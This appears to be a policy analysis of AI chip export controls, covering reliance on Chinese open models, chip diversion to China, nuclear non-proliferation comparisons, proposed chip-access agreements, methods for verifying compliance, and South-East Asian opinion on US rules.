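Most countries rent advanced AI, either as a finished model or as computing time from a cloud company. Renting costs little at first and requires no chip imports. But in June, companies that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers.

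A downloadable model avoids that risk, because nobody can switch off a copy on a local server. Many of the most popular ones are Chinese. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week of the cut-off, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that offers access to many companies' models, all came from Chinese firms, and that such models had spread in developing countries because they performed well for their price. The order reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, so it can explain very little of that week's figures. Cheap Chinese models were already winning customers before the ban, though it may well have led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, as the Washington research group CEPA later argued.

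American controls probably did more to shape the supply. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China has concentrated on spreading cheap open models because of constraints that the paper attributes largely to US export controls. The controls seem to have encouraged a Chinese substitute for American models before one for American chips.

These models are good, but they don't match the best closed models at everything. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments tested how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, could attack computer systems. In a simulated break-in with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A country that had only Kimi K3 for cyber defence could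 face attackers with a better model.

A country that downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 linked processors, and a country that rents them abroad again depends on foreign suppliers. Beijing could also keep the next generation of Chinese models at home, and in July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of open models.

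### The scale of diversion

Diversion of AI chips, unlike the national programmes, must have begun after the controls, because Chinese companies could previously import the chips legally. Nobody knows its full extent. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder, alleging that $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips went to China through South-East Asia. At Epoch AI's price for a B300, that sum would buy about 60,000 B300s, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. The allegation against Megaspeed, which the company denies, involves three times as much.

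One online forecaster expected China to acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s in 2026. Legally imported H200s would provide about 60 per cent and Huawei chips about 25 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent, equal to roughly 48,000 B300s, would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. The forecaster's range for the total was 150,000 to 600,000, and the Huawei estimate was far below Epoch AI's, so even the approximate share of smuggled chips is uncertain.

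These figures reflect demand in China more than the wishes of the countries along the route. The companies involved stand to make money whatever their governments think of the rules. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia all investigated suspected diversion in 2026. Their investigations are evidence against the idea that they tolerate smuggling as a protest, although American pressure gave them another reason to act.

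### China's response and everyone else's

China has responded to the controls. It wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and set up a national investment fund for it in 2014, but Fortune reports that the push for self-sufficiency picked up after the Biden administration restricted chips and chipmaking tools. Critics of the controls often treat this as a warning about what other countries will do.

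The comparison is weak because China's position is unusual. It is the target of the controls, and until January 2026 its companies were almost certain to be refused the best chips. It also has chip designers, factories, memory makers and a huge home market, so refusals can lead to orders for its own firms. Most third states can still buy American chips, with or without a licence, and few could make a substitute. They may resent the rules as much as China does and still have no better option than to keep buying. Nuclear research suggested the same pattern, with denial causing the longest delays where domestic production is slow.

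China's experience matters to third states mainly because it determines what Huawei can sell them. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that American export controls will not keep the most advanced AI from reaching other countries. Neil Shah, an analyst quoted by Fortune, similarly says that China is behind because of the controls but now has "their own silicon and their own software". Epoch AI's figures support the opposing view that manufacturing limits will keep Chinese chips scarce. It expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

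The controls have increased demand for Huawei's chips while making them harder to produce. With Nvidia's sales restricted, Chinese customers turned to Huawei. But its best chip of 2025, the 910C, contained processor parts from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Huawei cannot count on getting more of either. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese firms could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

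The memory shortage should ease, however. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei would still be far behind, but it could fill many more orders the size of Egypt's. If governments with access to Nvidia chips then began choosing Huawei and gave American licensing as the reason, that would be much better evidence from third states that the controls create rivals.

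## 2025 to 2026: the nuclear comparison and proposals for agreed criteria

Nuclear suppliers eventually wrote down what a buyer must do to receive their goods, though they later waived this requirement for India. The United States has published no condition that a country can meet to buy AI chips freely. Several writers have proposed one, usually modeled on the nuclear rules. Whether such a condition would work depends partly on how similar the two technologies are.

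### What chips share with nuclear material

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. The most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments can restrict them without affecting phones or cars. Like reactor fuel, they are physical goods that officials can count.

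Quantity matters for both computing power and fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the computing power behind an AI model to the amount of fissile material in a weapon, and cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between training computation and test scores. But the amount of plutonium in a warhead changes little over time, while developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a company can also avoid a legal threshold by training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. A fixed ceiling on chips therefore allows more capable AI every year, although the leading models also advance.

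### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips become outdated quickly, while plutonium stays usable for decades and India negotiated for a fuel reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors. A country that bought 10,000 H100s has the computing power of only about 2,600 newer GB300s. Belfield concludes that chips are hard to stockpile, so a supplier can withhold the next generation and soon leave the buyer unable to compete at the frontier. An exemption for chips is therefore easier to reverse than India's waiver, and a neighbour has less reason to fear a permanent advantage. The argument is weaker for a ministry that only wants to run existing models, since its old chips can still run them.

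Most chips also have civilian uses. The suppliers' 1992 condition imposed no burden on most NPT members, but a chip limit affects banks, hospitals and universities in countries that threaten nobody, so their governments have more reason to ask for something in return. India's separation plan has no good equivalent for chips. A reactor is either on the inspected list or not, but the same processor can translate documents and pick out military targets on the same day. Pakistan's argument about uranium does apply to chips. Importing chips for civilian use could free a country's other chips for its armed forces, just as importing fuel could free Indian uranium for bombs.

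Computing power, unlike uranium, can be used remotely, and a company can rent it on another continent by the hour. This makes exclusion from chip exports less severe, and may be one reason no third state has reacted to chip rules as Pakistan did to the nuclear agreement with India. It also makes inspection less useful, since an inspector can confirm that the processors are in Malaysia but not who is using them.

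The legal difference between the two cases may matter most. In 2008, NPT members could complain that India was getting the benefits of a bargain it had never accepted. Malaysia and Brazil have made no such bargain over AI, so they cannot accuse the United States of breaking one. No state left the NPT over India's waiver, but that offers Washington little reassurance, because a government that resents a chip rule can buy from Huawei without having to leave a treaty.

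### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, wants to create the missing bargain. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for training the largest AI models and monitor whether states followed them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met those standards.

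The agreement could start with the active support of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the key steps of chip production. Belfield expects them to join because they worry about China and about dangerous AI, and because they would not want a "compute haven", like a tax haven, to undercut their own AI laws. Other states would join to keep their supply of chips.

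A member would have to regulate very large training runs on its territory. Belfield takes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold. Developers would have to tell the government before such a run, protect the model from theft, report their large data centres and share safety test results. The member would also have to track its advanced chips. A country whose companies train nothing on that scale would mainly have to pass the law and track its chips.

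States outside the agreement could no longer build up large stocks of new chips, though they could still buy ordinary chips and small amounts of advanced ones. They could regain access by meeting the standards, after which the members "can reassess". Belfield sets no deadline for that decision and describes no way to appeal it.

The plan has four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
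2. Suppliers record every change of owner, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Members require security features in the chips themselves, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members withhold large quantities of chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The first three phases make existing export controls stricter, and only the fourth gives outside countries something to qualify for. If the suppliers stopped after the third, countries such as Malaysia would be monitored more closely and still have no published route to better treatment.

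Belfield acknowledged that critics could attack the agreement, as they do the NPT, for dividing states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not, and predicted that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their imports. The UAE has since negotiated generous terms without such an agreement, so it has little reason to accept common criteria now.

Belfield also argues that the agreement would be fairer to China than the ban then in force, because it would give China a way to regain access. But Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, and Beijing would be unlikely to put much trust in a process that let its rivals decide whether it had complied.

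The nuclear suppliers had a written criterion for 16 years and then exempted India, an important partner, from it. A chip agreement would therefore need not only a rule about access but also a rule about exemptions, which Belfield's outline lacks.

### Licences that buyers can earn their way out of

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. In this part of their paper, they are mainly concerned about terrorists and small pariah states. They hope even China would guard its chips out of self-interest, as Russia did when it accepted American help to secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

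Under the paper's scheme, a seller applies for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a strong record of compliance could earn an exemption, provided they reported every resale or move. More officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. Officials would also confirm the disposal of old chips to prevent secret resale. The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and sends them to China, similar to what Megaspeed was later alleged to have done.

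Such an exemption depends on a company's conduct rather than its country, so a careful Malaysian data centre could qualify as easily as an American one. But new companies would be at a disadvantage because they have no record, while the big American cloud companies have long ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't define a strong record, so officials would have almost as much discretion as they have over the UAE's list of approved buyers.

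*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing a worldwide system that could halt any training run above a set amount of computation, using chip registries, export controls and limits on chip production. The system would bind the United States and China as well as their customers. That answers the complaint that strong states exempt themselves, but it would also require the most from the two governments whose consent it needs. The paper does not assume that they are willing.

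### What inspectors could check in 2026

All these plans work only if someone can verify compliance. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 possible methods by how close they are to use. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use, analysis of customs data |
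| Needs engineering but no new science | Software that checks a chip's location, a chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's total computation, proof of how a company trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within two thousandths, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres each way and the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply is less informative, because a poor connection could also cause it. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up several dozen such servers and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

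Checking what a chip is doing is much harder. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Reliable counters inside the chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated that long. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by several years until at least 2030, so buyers might be able to turn to Huawei at about the time suppliers get the tools to enforce an agreement.

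For now, a fair criterion would have to concern where chips are and who owns them, because officials can check both. If the criterion were a promise about how a country will use its chips, the supplier could not verify it and the country could not prove its good faith.

Better engineering can't remove the objection that an off-switch would let a foreign government disable a country's chips. Ansari points out that the IAEA inspects with the consent of member states and has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. Governments that lost access to Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026 are unlikely to welcome chips that could be disabled in the same way.

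### Four tests of legitimacy

A government has better reason to accept a rule as legitimate if it had some say in the decision, the supplier publishes its criteria, and the country can qualify or appeal and gets something for complying. The table applies these tests from a third state's point of view. The text of a rule cannot show whether those bound by it actually accept it as legitimate.

| | India's waiver, 2008 | Three tiers, January 2025 | UAE's status, July 2026 | Five-country rule, November 2026 |
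|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The nuclear suppliers, by consensus | The United States, with comments invited after publication | The United States, without public consultation | The United States, with comments invited after the rule took effect |
| Did it publish criteria? | No, only a list of India's own steps | For companies, but not for the first tier | No, only its reasons for favouring the UAE | Only a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" |
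| Can a state qualify or appeal? | No | No stated route into the first tier, but companies could qualify | No, though companies in the UAE can apply | No stated route off the list, but companies can apply for licences |
| What does it get for complying? | Nothing new | A doubled cap for governments that gave assurances, and far more chips for approved companies | Nothing promised to other states | Nothing promised to governments |

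None of the four does well. India's waiver involved the most governments, but nearly all were suppliers or their allies, and Pakistan had no vote. The three-tier rule does best on criteria and rewards, yet it drew the loudest public protests. Poland and Switzerland cared more about being excluded from the first tier than about the second tier's quite generous terms. They were also freer to complain than Singapore was in November 2026. A well-designed rule may therefore earn less public acceptance than a worse one that governments are afraid to criticise.

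Belfield's agreement would do better on criteria and on rewards for compliance, but it would change little about who decides, because the chip producers could run it among themselves.

### Views from Asia, Africa and Latin America

Malaysia's experience suggests that compliance does not always bring rewards. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of powerful American AI chips, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. Sixteen months later BIS put it on the list of five. Washington may have had good grounds, since a permit law works only if it is enforced. Eco-Business argues that many governments in the region are willing to act but lack the staff and expertise to trace company ownership and monitor data centres. If that is right, a supplier would reduce smuggling more by training customs officers than by imposing another downgrade.

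Writers in South-East Asia objected early to their countries being ranked. When the three tiers appeared, Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US’ Heightened Export Controls?*, by a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS institute and a trade consultant, noted that every country in the region fell into the middle tier except Cambodia and Myanmar, which were under American arms embargoes. The pair feared that sorting countries by their perceived risk to American security would complicate joint research and regional supply chains. Singapore had a lot to lose, since in 2023 it exported $6.4 billion of chipmaking equipment to China and $1.5 billion to the United States.

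They quoted a Chinese saying that a cornered dog will jump over the wall, and warned that the controls might push the region to rely less on foreign technology. Most of their advice was more moderate, however, and amounted to hedging and bargaining within the system. They said companies should negotiate exclusions, governments should pass their own export control laws, and the region should attract investment from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

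The best regional opinion data come from the same institute's survey, *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), which polled 2,008 officials, researchers, business people and others in January and February 2026. Its questions on trade, international law and regional leadership do not mention AI chips or tiers, and no other opinion survey seems to have asked about them. The answers do show how much people in four of the five countries that BIS later singled out trusted the United States.

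| | Most confident in the US to uphold international law, 2025 | 2026 | Would choose China over the US if forced, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 12.3% | 4.2% | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Malaysia | 18.3% | 17.5% | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Singapore | 20.2% | 11.8% | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Thailand | 25.0% | 21.6% | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| All South-East Asia | 26.5% | 22.3% | 47.7% | 52.0% |

Chip policy probably explains little of this. All four countries had been in the same tier, yet opinion moved sharply in Singapore and hardly at all in Malaysia. Lin and colleagues link falling confidence in the United States on free trade to its tariffs. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that, in the same survey, respondents in most of the region most often chose American trade measures as the factor likely to damage views of the United States, including 50 per cent in Singapore and 40.3 per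 cent in Malaysia. They may well have been thinking of tariffs. Still, the region already doubted American fairness before the November rule, which makes a new restriction harder to accept.

At the United Nations, developing countries have talked more about the shortage of computing power than about who licenses it. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. That July the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-sponsored resolution calling for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States joined the consensus six months before it sorted countries into tiers, but the resolution is not binding and does not mention chip rules. In 2025 the assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all its members but has no power over export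 licences.

Governments have made similar appeals at other meetings. African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund at a summit in Kigali in April 2025, and that July Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told other BRICS leaders that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. These appeals concern inequality in general and would apply even if the United States abolished its tiers, because most African countries could not afford a large cluster of chips whatever their licensing status. Ansari cites research that calls such places the "Compute Desert" and finds that they have few prospects of influencing AI by controlling hardware.

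### The case for discretion

Defenders of American practice can reply that a supplier owes nobody its chips, since no treaty entitles anyone to them and private companies make them at great expense. Discretion also has practical advantages. If BIS published an exact test, a buyer could do only the minimum, and smugglers would know which countries they could safely route chips through. G42 cut its ties to Chinese suppliers because American officials could keep asking for more. A fixed rule might have let it keep some of those ties.

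The claim about ownership is weaker than it sounds, because the United States controls chips made in Taiwan only by applying its own law abroad. It may have good security reasons to do so, but it is restricting other countries' trade as well as its own.

Discretion also gives a supplier leverage only if buyers believe their conduct will affect its decisions. Malaysia cannot tell whether BIS considered its permit law too weak, considered it badly enforced, or ignored it. A government in that position has less reason to make further reforms. The supplier's leverage will also shrink as Huawei produces more chips.

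BIS could publish the customs checks, inspections and prosecutions that would get a country off the November list, while keeping an exception for national security. It could then still refuse a country that had met every condition, but it would have to do so openly.
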